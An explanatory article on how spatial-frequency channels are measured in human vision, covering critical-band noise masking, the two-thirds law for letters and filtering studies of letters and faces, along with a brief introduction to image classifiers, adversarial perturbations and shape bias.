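# Measuring spatial-frequency channels in people and neural networks

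## Spatial frequency, channels and two ways to measure them

A spatial-frequency channel is the band of image detail, from coarse to fine, that an observer relies on to recognise something. A reader naming a printed letter, for example, uses some of the detail in its shape but gets little from the finest irregularities of the ink. Psychophysicists, who study perception by measuring how people respond to controlled stimuli, have measured channels for striped patterns, letters and faces. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of test to 14 people and 76 neural networks. They found that people sorting photographs into categories rely on a band of about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The technique they used began in hearing research at the laboratories of the American telephone company.

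### Units of image detail

Suppose a picket fence with 40 pales spans the width of a printed photograph 10 cm wide. Each pale and the gap beside it make one cycle of light and dark, so the fence has a spatial frequency of 40 cycles per image at any viewing distance. Its frequency in cycles per degree of the visual field depends on the distance. From 57 cm away, the photograph spans about 10 degrees, so the fence has a frequency of about 4 cycles per degree. From 285 cm, the photograph spans about 2 degrees, and the frequency rises to about 20 cycles per degree. Researchers who work with text often use cycles per letter, measured across the width of one letter, which also stays the same at any distance. If the photograph includes a sign with letters 1 cm wide, detail as fine as the fence has a frequency of 4 cycles per letter.

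A network receives a grid of pixels and has no viewing distance, so cycles per image is the unit that works for both people and networks. The 2023 experiment used images of 224 by 224 pixels, which can contain at most 112 cycles across their width because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel.

Most pictures contain many spatial frequencies. Fourier analysis treats any image as a sum of striped patterns (gratings) of different frequencies, orientations and strengths. A program can filter an image by removing some of these gratings and adding up the rest. A low-pass filter keeps frequencies below a cutoff, which leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps frequencies above a cutoff, which leaves the fine edges. A band-pass filter keeps frequencies between two limits. Researchers express the width of a band in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency,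 so the width is $\log_2(f_{high}/f_{low})$. For example, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave wide, and the band from 28 to 112 is two.

Contrast measures how far the light and dark parts of a pattern stand apart. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings*, used the definition

$$m = \frac{L_{max} - L_{min}}{2L_{mean}}$$

where $L$ is luminance, the amount of light coming off the screen. A blank field has a contrast of 0, and stripes that run from full black to twice the mean luminance have a contrast of 1. A threshold is the contrast, or the strength of some interference, at which an observer's performance reaches a set level. Experimenters choose the level, and they choose differently, so thresholds from two laboratories are seldom directly comparable.

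Noise is random variation added to a picture or a sound. To make Gaussian noise for a picture, a program draws a random number for every pixel from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to that pixel's brightness. The standard deviation of the curve sets the strength of the noise, and about two thirds of the pixels shift by less than one standard deviation. If black is 0 and white is 1, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a faint grain, and 0.16, the strongest that Subramanian and colleagues used, looks something like heavy snow on an old television. This noise is "white", meaning it has equal power at every frequency. Band-pass filtering leaves grain of only one coarseness, which looks like soft blotches for a low band and fine sand for a high one.

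### Fletcher's critical band

Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how much of a noise's frequency range interferes with hearing a tone. In the experiment that made his 1940 paper famous, a listener tried to hear a steady tone against a band of noise centred on the tone's frequency, and Fletcher varied the width of the band. *Detection of Tones Masked by Noise* (Ahumada, 1967) gives the widths as 30, 200, 500, 1000, 4000 and 8000 Hz. The threshold was the tone power at which the listener reported hearing the tone half the time. When the band was narrow, widening it raised the threshold in proportion to its width, but past a certain width, further widening had no effect on the threshold.

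Fletcher's explanation was that the listener hears the tone through an internal filter which passes only sounds near the tone's frequency. Noise inside the filter competes with the tone, and noise outside it never arrives at the point where the listener makes the decision. Let $N_0$ be the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth, $W$ the width of the noise band, $W_0$ the width of the internal filter and $c$ a constant. The tone power at threshold is then

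$$S = c\,N_0 W \;\text{ for } W < W_0, \qquad S = c\,N_0 W_0 \;\text{ for } W \ge W_0.$$

Fletcher set $c$ to 1 and estimated $W_0$, which he named the critical band, from the bend between the two regimes. It was 48 Hz for a 500 Hz tone and 65 Hz for a 1000 Hz tone. On this model, noise 8000 Hz wide hides the 1000 Hz tone no better than noise 65 Hz wide, even though it contains more than a hundred times the power.

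Allen (1996), in *Harvey Fletcher's role in the creation of communication acoustics*, traces the critical band to a 1933 paper by Fletcher and his colleague Munson. Fletcher's 1940 paper, which began as a dinner address to physics teachers, reports the band-widening experiment without giving its methods. Allen also rejects the common claim, which Ahumada repeats, that Fletcher assumed a filter with a flat top and vertical sides.

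The estimates are also imprecise. Fletcher trusted his only to within a factor of two, and the later ones that Ahumada collected for tones of 800 or 1000 Hz range from 65 to 500 Hz. Ahumada's main objection to the method is that the listener's filter may change as the experimenter changes the noise. With a very narrow band of noise, for instance, a listener may switch from listening for a tone that stands out to listening for a rise in the level of a wavering one. The same concern applies to masking experiments in vision.

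### Gratings and parallel filters

Fergus Campbell and John Robson found evidence at Cambridge in 1968 that vision also has filters. They displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube and, as the only observers, turned up the contrast until the stripes were barely visible.

Their argument depends on the fact that a square-wave grating, whose bars switch abruptly between light and dark, is the sum of a smooth sine-wave grating at the same frequency (the fundamental) and weaker sine waves at three, five, seven times that frequency and so on (the harmonics). If the square wave has contrast $m$, its fundamental has contrast $4m/\pi$, about $1.27m$, and its third harmonic has a third of that. If people detect only the fundamental near threshold, they should be able to see a square wave at a contrast 1.27 times lower than a sine wave needs. From 1 to 35 cycles per degree, Campbell's own ratio of sine-wave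 to square-wave threshold was 1.28, with a standard error of 0.025.

In a second experiment, the screen switched back and forth between a sine wave and a square wave with equal fundamentals, while the observer raised the contrast of both until the switching became visible. This happened when the third harmonic reached the contrast at which it would be visible alone, as if the much stronger fundamental were absent. For gratings of 8 cycles per degree, seeing the switching took about 40 times the contrast needed to see any stripes.

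Campbell and Robson found that one broad filter feeding one detector could not explain the data, because at low frequencies such a detector should have gained more from the harmonics than the observers did. They proposed instead many detectors in parallel, each behind a narrow filter tuned to a different spatial frequency. They could not determine "at all precisely" how narrow the filters were, but their evidence suggested that a filter is much less sensitive at three times or a third of its best frequency. In their closing paragraph, they described even narrower filters, which hardly respond one octave from their best frequency.

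The same paper contains the contrast sensitivity function, the curve that people most easily confuse with a channel. It plots an observer's contrast sensitivity against spatial frequency. Sensitivity at each frequency is the inverse of the threshold contrast, so a person who needs a contrast of 0.005 to detect a grating has a sensitivity of 200. At the longer viewing distance, 285 cm, Campbell's function peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell on both sides. The fence in the photograph would be at that peak when viewed from 57 cm and far down the high-frequency side when viewed from 285 cm.

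On Campbell and Robson's account, the contrast sensitivity function is the outer envelope of the individual filters' curves. It describes which gratings a person can detect across the whole range of frequencies, but not which filters that person uses to tell a bear from a dog when all the relevant detail is plainly visible. Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004) say that research on gratings answers the easier question, "How do I tell whether the screen is blank?" Recognition requires the observer to choose among learned categories.

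Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied Fletcher's noise method to the harder problem of identifying letters and found that people use a single narrow band of spatial frequencies. Since then, researchers studying recognition have used "channel" to mean the band an observer relies on in a particular task, whereas Campbell and Robson used it for each of the visual system's many filters.

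### Masking and filtering

Critical-band masking keeps all of the picture's frequencies and adds noise to one frequency band at a time. The threshold for each band is either the noise strength that lowers accuracy to a set level or the contrast the picture needs to reach that level in fixed noise. The more the observer relies on a band, the less noise it takes to impair recognition. Sensitivity to noise, plotted against frequency, usually forms a single hump, summarised by three numbers: the centre frequency, where noise does most harm; the bandwidth, which is the hump's full width at half its height, in octaves; and the peak noise sensitivity, which is how strongly noise harms recognition at the centre frequency. Fletcher could centre his noise on a tone, but a photograph has no such frequency, so vision experimenters usually move the noise from band to band, or shift the cutoff of low-pass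 or high-pass noise, to find where it impairs recognition.

In band-pass filtering, the experimenter removes everything in a picture outside one frequency band and tests whether people can still recognise what remains. This shows whether that band is enough on its own, but not whether people normally use it. Oruc and Landy point out in *Letter identification* that every frequency band of a letter contains information that would identify it, although masking shows that people use a narrow one. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters*, cite studies in which people named 80% of blurred letters correctly with nothing left above a cutoff of 0.9 cycles per letter. The band most useful for reading letters peaks at about 1.7 cycles per letter even for tiny print, so people can evidently use information that they don't normally rely on.

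Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, tried both approaches on the same three observers, again all authors. For letters about 1.3 degrees high, filtering the letter gave a useful band centred at 2.6 cycles per letter with a bandwidth of 0.67 octaves, while filtering the noise gave a centre of 3.2 cycles per letter and a bandwidth of 2.1 octaves. The centres roughly agree, but the second bandwidth is about three times the first. Ahumada's worry also proved justified in vision, since the observers used frequencies 1.75 times higher when the experimenters added white noise to the largest letters. The measured bandwidth therefore depends on both the observer and the method, so a comparison between people and networks is safest when both take the identical test.

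### Terms for the networks

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each category in a fixed list. Its answer is the most probable category. Training a neural-network classifier on labelled examples adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the image, applying the same weights at every position, and later layers combine the detectors' outputs over larger and larger areas. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, appears repeatedly in these experiments. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

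An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. The standard way to compute one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker works out how the loss $L$ would change with each pixel value, moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

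After each step, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the image back within a budget $\epsilon$, which caps the total change. An $L_\infty$ budget limits how far any single value may move. Subramanian and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels between black and white, and repeated the step up to 32 times. An $L_2$ budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes. On the same scale, an $L_2$ budget of 3 lets an attacker shift all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by about two levels each, or flip nine of them from one extreme to the other. White-box accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly when the attacker knows all its weights.

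At each stage of adversarial training, the program computes perturbations of the training images to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. A larger perturbation budget makes the training stronger.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised a test of shape bias that uses cue-conflict images, such as a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture decisions that follow the shape. An observer who answers by shape on 60 images, by texture on 20 and with an unrelated category on 20 has a shape bias of 60/80, or 0.75. Human observers score about 0.99, and many convolutional networks score far lower.

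Spatial-frequency channels might explain why networks are fooled by changes that people ignore. Subramanian and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial perturbations carry most of their power at high spatial frequencies. If a network relies on fine detail outside the human channel, a change confined to that detail could alter the network's answer without changing a person's, even if the person notices it. But masking noise is random, whereas PGD fits its perturbation to one particular network. A network might tolerate a lot of random noise in a band where a tiny fitted change would fool it, so the explanation needs to be tested by experiment.

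## Noise masking of letters: the first recognition channel

In *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, Solomon and Pelli applied Fletcher's noise method to both letters and gratings. They reported finding the same filter with both, and concluded that a single visual filter mediates and limits letter recognition at any one size.

A grating has only one frequency, so an observer looking for it can do no better than use the filter that responds best to that frequency. Masking a grating therefore shows roughly how wide one of Campbell and Robson's filters is. A letter has useful detail in every band, so an observer could gain by combining several filters. If people did that, noise would harm them over a wider band for letters than for gratings, but Solomon and Pelli found no such difference.

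Pelli went on to study how the channel moves when the letters change, and reported the results with Majaj, Kurshan and Palomares in *The role of spatial frequency channels in letter identification* (2002).

### Deriving a filter from thresholds

In these experiments, an observer names a letter shown in noise, and the experimenter varies the letter's contrast to find the threshold. Threshold energy is the letter's squared contrast at threshold, summed over its area. As in Fletcher's model, this energy rises in proportion to the noise power passing through the observer's filter, and the filter stays the same whatever the noise.

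Suppose the noise is low-pass, with equal power density $N$ at every frequency up to a cutoff $c$. A picture has two dimensions, so its noise contains gratings at every orientation, and there is more room for different gratings at high frequencies than at low ones. The noise power between $f$ and $f + df$ is therefore $2\pi f N\,df$, the density multiplied by the area of a thin ring. Let $G(f)$ be the filter's gain, the share of noise power that it passes at frequency $f$. If $E_0$ is the threshold energy without added noise and $k$ is a constant, then

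$$E_{low}(c) = E_0 + kN\int_0^{c} G(f)\,2\pi f\,df.$$

Raising the cutoff slightly adds one thin ring of noise at frequency $c$ and changes nothing else, so any rise in the threshold must come from that ring. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and rearranging gives

$$G(c) = \frac{1}{2\pi k N c}\,\frac{dE_{low}}{dc}.$$

The more steeply the threshold rises as the cutoff moves past a frequency, the more the filter passes at that frequency. The constant $k$ is unknown, so the method gives the filter's shape but not its absolute height.

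With high-pass noise, the integral runs from $c$ upwards. Raising the cutoff now removes a ring of noise, and the threshold falls:

$$\frac{dE_{high}}{dc} = -2\pi k N c\,G(c).$$

This is the same expression with the sign reversed, so both kinds of noise should give the same $G$ for an observer with one fixed filter.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose noise at all frequencies raises an observer's threshold energy by 100 units, and filtered noise raises it by these amounts:

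| Cutoff (cycles per letter) | Rise with low-pass noise | Rise with high-pass noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Moving the low-pass cutoff from 2 to 3 cycles per letter adds 40 units, and moving it from 3 to 4 adds 35. The ring between 2 and 3 has an area of $\pi(3^2 - 2^2) = 5\pi$, and the ring between 3 and 4 has an area of $7\pi$. Dividing each rise by its ring's area gives relative gains of 8 and 5. Below 2 cycles per letter, the rise of 10 over an area of $4\pi$ gives a gain of 2.5. The filter is most sensitive between 2 and 3 cycles per letter, and its sensitivity falls off on both sides. The high-pass column gives the same gains, since its values fall by 40 and then by 35.

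The last column is a test of the assumption that the filter stays fixed. At any cutoff, the low-pass and high-pass noises together make up the full noise, so the rises they cause separately should add up to the rise from the full noise. In symbols,

$$[E_{low}(c) - E_0] + [E_{high}(c) - E_0] = E_{all} - E_0.$$

### Off-frequency looking

An ideal observer is a calculation that knows every letter's exact shape and the noise's statistics, and makes the best possible use of both. It sets a limit that no person or machine can beat on the same task, and it would fail the additivity test. When it has to choose between two letters, its ability to tell them apart, $d'$, is given by

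$$d'^2 = \int \frac{|D(f)|^2}{N(f)}\,df,$$

where $D(f)$ is the difference between the two letters at frequency $f$ and $N(f)$ is the noise there. Frequencies with little noise contribute most. If the noise stops at 3 cycles per letter, the ideal observer ignores everything below that and identifies the letter from the clean detail above it, even at a tiny contrast.

A person cannot do quite that well, because the visual system adds noise of its own, but someone with many parallel filters could still switch to one that the noise hardly affects. This is called off-frequency looking, and its equivalent in hearing is off-frequency listening. In the example above, an observer who switched to a higher filter in low-pass noise and a lower one in high-pass noise might show rises of only 15 and 20 at a cutoff of 3 cycles per letter. These add up to 35, far less than the 100 that the full noise causes.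 The two estimates of the filter would also disagree. Low-pass noise would have little effect until its cutoff reached the higher filters, so the filter derived from it would be too high in frequency, and the one derived from high-pass noise would be too low.

Surprisingly, observers in the 2002 letter experiments seemed to keep using the same channel in filtered noise, even though they could have switched to a clearer one (Young and Smithson, 2014, *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*).

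People differ from the ideal observer at low frequencies too. Solomon and Pelli found that the ideal observer, given the same task, relied on low frequencies with no fall-off at the bottom end, whereas people relied on a band that fell off on both sides. The coarsest detail in a letter therefore helps to identify it, but people make little use of that detail. Solomon and Pelli attributed the low-frequency fall-off to the limits of human vision, since nothing in the letters would produce it. Young and Smithson later reached a consistent result by calculating how easily a template-matching program would confuse one letter with another.

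### How wide the channel is

Later papers usually quote a bandwidth of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves for letters. A channel with that width at half height, centred on 3 cycles per letter, spans about 1.7 to 5.2 cycles per letter. The spread is large, with one standard deviation either way covering 0.9 to 2.3 octaves.

Researchers disagree about the bandwidth that the 1994 experiment found. Young and Smithson take it as 1 octave. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, give it as about 2 octaves, and Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, cite the experiment in support of a filter 1.5 octaves wide. Some of the disagreement may come from different ways of summarising a curve. A "narrow channel" for letters means a band between one and two octaves wide,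 which Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) also reported as the consensus in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*.

Estimates of the channel's spatial frequency show a similar spread. Gold and colleagues give the consensus as 2 to 6 cycles per letter, whereas Chung and colleagues give a range of 1 to 3. Letter size explains much of this difference.

### The stroke-frequency law

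If letter recognition were scale invariant, people would process letters the same way at every size, and the channel would stay at the same number of cycles per letter. Doubling a letter's size would then halve the channel's frequency in cycles per degree, just as it halves all the frequencies in the letter. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!*, a 1997 abstract, reported noise masking with three Roman fonts (Bookman, Künstler and Sloan) and Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. The researchers had expected scale invariance and did not find it.

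To compare such different alphabets, they needed a measure of how densely the lines of a letter are packed. Majaj and colleagues call it stroke frequency. Draw a horizontal slice through a letter, count the lines it crosses, average over slices and over the whole alphabet, and divide by the letter's width in degrees. A slice through a capital H crosses two lines almost everywhere, for example, and a slice through an I crosses one. In the form that Young and Smithson give, the law for ordinary, sharp-edged letters is

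$$\frac{f_{channel}}{10} = \left(\frac{f_{stroke}}{10}\right)^{2/3}$$

with the channel frequency in cycles per degree and the stroke frequency in strokes per degree. Under scale invariance the exponent would be 1. If people always used the same band on the retina, however large the letter, it would be 0.

Young and Smithson used lower-case Courier letters 1 degree high, with a stroke frequency of 1.57 strokes per degree. The right-hand side is then $0.157^{2/3} = 0.291$, so the channel should be centred on 2.91 cycles per degree, which is also 2.91 cycles per letter for a letter 1 degree across.

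When the same letters are made eight times as large, their stroke frequency falls to about 0.2 strokes per degree. Since $8^{2/3} = 4$, the channel frequency falls only fourfold, to 0.73 cycles per degree. The letters now span 8 degrees, so this is 5.8 cycles per letter. Relative to the letter, people use detail twice as fine as before. In general, the channel frequency in cycles per letter grows as the cube root of the letter's size.

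Kwon and Legge quote measurements by Majaj and colleagues over a much larger range of letter sizes. The channel frequency rose from 1.7 cycles per letter for letters of 0.16 degrees to 7.7 for those of 16 degrees. That is a factor of 4.5, close to the 4.6 expected if frequency grows as the cube root of size. People therefore seem to identify very large letters by relatively fine features such as edges, and very small ones by the rough arrangement of their strokes.

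This mismatch lowers efficiency, which is the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by a person's. A person who needs ten times the ideal observer's energy has an efficiency of 10%. According to *Letter identification is not scale invariant!*, efficiency rises and then falls as stroke frequency increases, which fits a simple model in which people do worse the further their channel is from the stroke frequency. In the equation, the channel and stroke frequencies are equal at 10 cycles per degree. Courier letters have this stroke frequency when they are about 0.16 degrees high, roughly the size of 6-point print at 40 cm.

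Majaj and colleagues concluded that the signal, rather than the observer's choice, determines which channel people use. Part of their evidence was that when they filtered some frequencies out of letters, the channel followed the frequencies that remained. Young and Smithson explored this idea with a more natural filter, the blur that an imperfect eye produces. They simulated three types of optical distortion, including defocus, at a strength equivalent to a focusing error of 2.7 dioptres. They then masked the letters with noise one octave wide, centred on one of eight frequencies from 1 to 14 cycles per degree.

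Blur lowered the frequency at which noise most impaired recognition. Blur removes more contrast at high frequencies than at low ones, but Young and Smithson found that a model of this loss did not predict the shift. To fit the data, they had to move the channel itself to a lower frequency. The distortion changed from trial to trial, so observers were adjusting to each letter as it appeared. This makes observers' failure to avoid noise in the 2002 experiments harder to attribute to a simple inability to change channels.

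### Strong noise and channel switching

In a 2009 paper based on their experiments, Oruc and Landy argued that people can change channels to avoid noise and that Majaj and colleagues had used noise too weak to make them do it. They also offered an explanation for why the channel depends on letter size.

In the first experiment, observers saw a letter for 150 milliseconds and picked it out of five alternatives. The letters came in three sizes, with noise in different frequency bands. The channel's frequency changed with letter size, as Majaj and colleagues had found. Oruc and Landy then ran an ideal observer on the same task, with internal noise shaped so that its sensitivity to gratings matched the human contrast sensitivity function. This observer has no channels and could use any frequency, yet its most sensitive band also depended on letter size.

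Contrast sensitivity depends on cycles per degree, while the information in a letter depends on cycles per letter. As a letter grows, its coarse detail moves to very low frequencies on the retina, where people are less sensitive, so the best band becomes a compromise between the frequencies that are informative about the letter and those the eye sees well. Chung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for central and peripheral vision. An ideal observer with human contrast sensitivity accounted for the band that people used, without assuming that they select a channel.

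The algebra of the ideal observer shows why it can appear to have a channel. Its threshold energy is $E = K/\int \frac{s(f)}{N(f)}\,df$, where $s(f)$ is the information that distinguishes the letters at each frequency and $K$ is a constant. Let $N_i(f)$ be its internal noise, and add a small amount of external noise, $n(f)$. To a first approximation, the threshold rises by

$$\Delta E \approx \frac{E_0^2}{K}\int \frac{s(f)}{N_i(f)^2}\,n(f)\,df.$$

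This has the same form as the equation for a fixed filter, with $s/N_i^2$ in place of the filter's gain and the ring's area. In weak noise, the rises in threshold caused by low-pass and high-pass noise therefore add up even for an observer with no filter, and masking produces a hump wherever the letters are informative and internal noise is low. The additivity test can distinguish a fixed filter from a flexible observer only when the external noise is strong enough to change which frequencies are worth using.

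Oruc and Landy's third experiment raised the masking noise through four levels, from 20% to 80%, and observers switched channels once the noise was strong enough. To see why strength matters, suppose a letter is equally informative at 3 and at 6 cycles per letter, and the observer's internal noise is 1 unit at 3 cycles and 5 units at 6 cycles. Adding 2 units of noise around 3 cycles brings the total there to 3 units, which is still less than the 5 units at 6 cycles. Adding 20 units brings the total to 21, so the observer does better to switch to 6 cycles. Young and Smithson conclude that switching becomes possible when the added noise dominates the internal noise, though people do not necessarily switch in the best way.

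In their second experiment, Oruc and Landy found that people do not always use the same frequencies as an ideal observer. They added white noise to the whole display to swamp the observers' internal noise and flatten their contrast sensitivity. The ideal observer then used the same number of cycles per letter at every size, but people continued to use more cycles per letter for larger letters, even though this should have made them perform worse. Oruc and Landy suggest that the size dependence is a long-term adaptation to the contrast sensitivity function, which a change in the display does not undo.

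Their challenge therefore refutes the claim that observers cannot choose their channel, which was much of the reason for treating the channel as a single mechanism. The measurements still show that people identifying letters in weak noise rely on one band, one to two octaves wide, and that the two-thirds power describes how it moves. But the band is better understood as the product of the information in the letters, the eye's sensitivity and long habit.

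When an experiment raises the noise in one band until recognition fails, the noise may become strong enough to push observers towards neighbouring frequencies. The measured sensitivity would then have a lower peak than the band they use when the picture is clean, and might also be broader.

### Size and photographs

Yancy, Majaj, Pelli and colleagues extended the two-thirds law to photographs. They showed seven observers 1,050 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through a square window 3, 6 or 12 degrees wide. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with noise in one of seven frequency bands at one of five strengths, including none, and observers sorted it into one of 16 categories. The channel was about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre frequency followed a two-thirds power of the picture's size. This result supports the exponent less firmly than the letter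 data do, because it comes from a conference poster and the sizes differ by only a factor of four.

If the cube-root rule holds, a human channel expressed in cycles per image applies only to a given viewing size. A person whose channel is centred on 40 cycles per image when a picture is 12 degrees wide would use about 25 when it is 3 degrees wide, a shift of two thirds of an octave. A comparison between a network's channel and a person's therefore depends partly on the size at which people viewed the pictures.

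## Filtering the image instead: letters, faces and photographs

Researchers have also searched for the most useful band by filtering the picture itself. Ginsburg, one of the first to try this, filtered faces and letters in the late 1970s and noted the lowest frequencies at which he could still recognise them. For faces, the best band was centred on 4 cycles per face width. He concluded that the lowest sufficient band describes an object best, and that finer detail is redundant for tasks such as recognising a letter. Other experimenters soon objected that people can also recognise faces from fine detail, and need it to tell toy tanks apart.

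Parish and Sperling (1991), in *Object spatial frequencies, retinal spatial frequencies, noise, and the efficiency of letter discrimination*, identified a problem with all of these comparisons. When people do badly with a band, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the band contains little information or they can't use the information it contains.

### Filtering step by step

Gold and colleagues filtered letters and faces 198 pixels high, each in a picture 256 pixels square. They first converted each pixel's luminance to a contrast $c(x,y)$ by subtracting the mean luminance and dividing the result by the mean, so a plain grey background has the value 0.

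The next step is the Fourier transform, which finds the strength and position of every grating in the picture. For a picture $n$ pixels square, the grating that completes $u$ cycles across the picture and $v$ cycles down it has the coefficient

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x,y} c(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/n}.$$

This is a complex number. Its size gives the grating's amplitude, or strength, and its angle gives the phase, or the position of the light and dark stripes. The grating's spatial frequency is $f = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ cycles per image.

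The program then multiplies each coefficient by a gain $H(f)$, which is 1 inside the chosen band and 0 outside it, and adds the surviving gratings back together:

$$c'(x,y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{u,v} H(f)\,F(u,v)\,e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/n}.$$

Suppose a filter keeps frequencies from 8 to 16 cycles per image. It keeps a grating with 6 cycles across and 8 down, which has a frequency of √(6² + 8²) = 10 cycles per image, and removes one with 3 across and 4 down, which has a frequency of 5. The frequency in cycles per object is the frequency in cycles per image multiplied by the fraction of the picture's height that the object fills. For an object 198 pixels high in a 256-pixel picture, 10 cycles per image is 7.7 cycles per object.

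Gold and colleagues used filters with sharp cutoffs, whereas Parish and Sperling let the gain fall gradually on either side of the band. Experimenters also have to decide whether to adjust the contrast. Most of the contrast in a typical photograph is at low frequencies, so its fine detail looks very faint when shown alone, and many experimenters amplify it.

Gold and colleagues also gave all ten letters the same average set of amplitudes, and did the same for the ten faces. Otherwise, an observer might have identified a letter just because it had unusually strong vertical stripes.

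### Computing efficiency

Because efficiency compares people with the ideal observer, it corrects for the amount of information in each band. To calculate it, researchers need the best possible rule for the task. In the letter experiment, this observer has an exact template $T_j$ of each filtered letter and receives a noisy picture $R$. If the noise is white and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of receiving $R$ when letter $j$ is present is proportional to

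$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (R_i - T_{ij})^2\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. Expanding the square gives $\sum R_i^2 - 2\sum R_iT_{ij} + \sum T_{ij}^2$. The first sum is the same for every letter, and so is the last, because all the templates have the same amplitudes. The best choice is therefore the letter with the largest $\sum_i R_iT_{ij}$, its correlation with the picture.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and the templates are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ for A and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ for B. If the received values are $(0.9, 0.2, -0.6, -1.1)$, the correlation is 2.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the ideal observer answers A. Gold and colleagues ran at least 600 simulated trials in each condition to find the contrast at which this rule was correct 67% of the time, then found the contrast at which people did equally well.

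Parish and Sperling used the ratio of signal to noise amplitude at threshold, $s/n$. Energy goes with the square of amplitude, so

$$\text{efficiency} = \left(\frac{(s/n)_{ideal}}{(s/n)_{human}}\right)^2.$$

A person who needs twice the ideal observer's signal-to-noise ratio has an efficiency of 25%.

Human efficiency varies widely between tasks. *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects* (Braje, Tjan and Legge, 1995) lists 60% for estimating the mean of a scatter plot, 25% for judging symmetry and 2.7 to 7.8% for recognising simple three-dimensional objects.

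### Letters in one band at a time

Parish and Sperling filtered the 26 capital letters into bands about two octaves wide and added noise filtered in the same way. Three people named each letter, with no time limit. In the lowest band, nobody could name the letters above chance, even without noise. In the next band, they reached only about 50% correct.

In the remaining bands, people tolerated more noise as the frequency rose, and they did best in the highest band, which had a mean frequency of 20 cycles per letter height. But higher bands contain more information. Since each band is two octaves wide, doubling its frequency quadruples the number of gratings in it, which should halve the signal-to-noise ratio an observer needs. The ideal observer's performance improved faster than people's, so human efficiency fell from a peak of 42% in the band with a mean frequency of 1.5 cycles per letter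 height to about 10% in the highest band.

The 42% figure is approximate. Parish and Sperling could not calculate the ideal observer's performance directly because the display rounded every pixel to one of 256 levels, so they simulated one observer slightly better than ideal and one slightly worse, and took the midpoint. The two observers' thresholds differed by a factor of about 2, so the true efficiency could be anywhere from about 21% to 84%.

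In Parish and Sperling's experiment, changing the viewing distance from 12 cm to 3.84 m had almost no effect, even though it changed the letters' size on the retina 32-fold. The few differences came from the visible edges of the screen's pixels at close range, and one observer removed most of them by squinting. In masking experiments, however, the channel shifts to more cycles per letter as letters grow, and a 32-fold change in size should shift it about threefold. The results probably differ because a person looking at an unfiltered letter can use one band or another, whereas Parish and Sperling's filter left only one. They also added noise in that band, so the eye's varying sensitivity to different frequencies mattered less.

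Gold and colleagues found a flatter curve for letters. Their observers saw letters 4 degrees high in flickering white noise for just under half a second, then clicked on one of ten unfiltered letters. With one-octave bands, efficiency stayed between about 0.5% and 1% from 2.2 to 35 cycles per letter height, and observers failed only at 70. With two-octave bands, efficiency peaked at 6.2 cycles per letter height but was only two to three times lower at 1.5 and 49.5.

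Flickering noise explains much of the gap between these efficiencies and Parish and Sperling's 42%. The ideal observer averages the changing noise over the whole presentation, which people do less well. When Gold and colleagues used still noise, letter efficiency rose three- to ninefold, to about 8% at best.

The curve could be nearly flat because observers have one very broad channel that takes in every band, or because they move a narrow channel to wherever the letter's detail is. To tell which, Gold and colleagues removed the noise outside the letter's band. This should help someone with a broad channel, which would otherwise let that noise in, but it made almost no difference to the one observer they tested. They concluded that people identify letters with a channel no more than two octaves wide and shift it to match the image.

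### Faces

Gold and colleagues reviewed the research on faces and found estimates of the best band ranging from 1 cycle per face to more than 25. They photographed ten people whom all the observers knew well and cropped away their hair and ears. Faces were much harder than letters to identify from a one-octave band. The two observers tested with these bands succeeded only when the bands were centred on 8.8 or 17.5 cycles per face height, and one of them succeeded with only one of the two, though the paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about which. With two-octave bands, all three observers identified faces in every band except the lowest, and did best at 6.2 cycles per face height, the same as for letters. Efficiency fell by a factor of 3 to 16 as the centre rose from there to 49.5.

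The ideal observer identified the faces in every band, so every band contained enough information to do the task. Gold and colleagues simulated an observer with one fixed channel to see whether that could explain why people failed in some bands. A channel one octave wide, centred on 9.3 cycles per face height, correctly predicted which one-octave bands people could use. But it also predicted an efficiency of 64% for faces in the best band and 21% for unfiltered faces, while people did about equally well with both. A channel three octaves wide predicted success in many bands where people failed.

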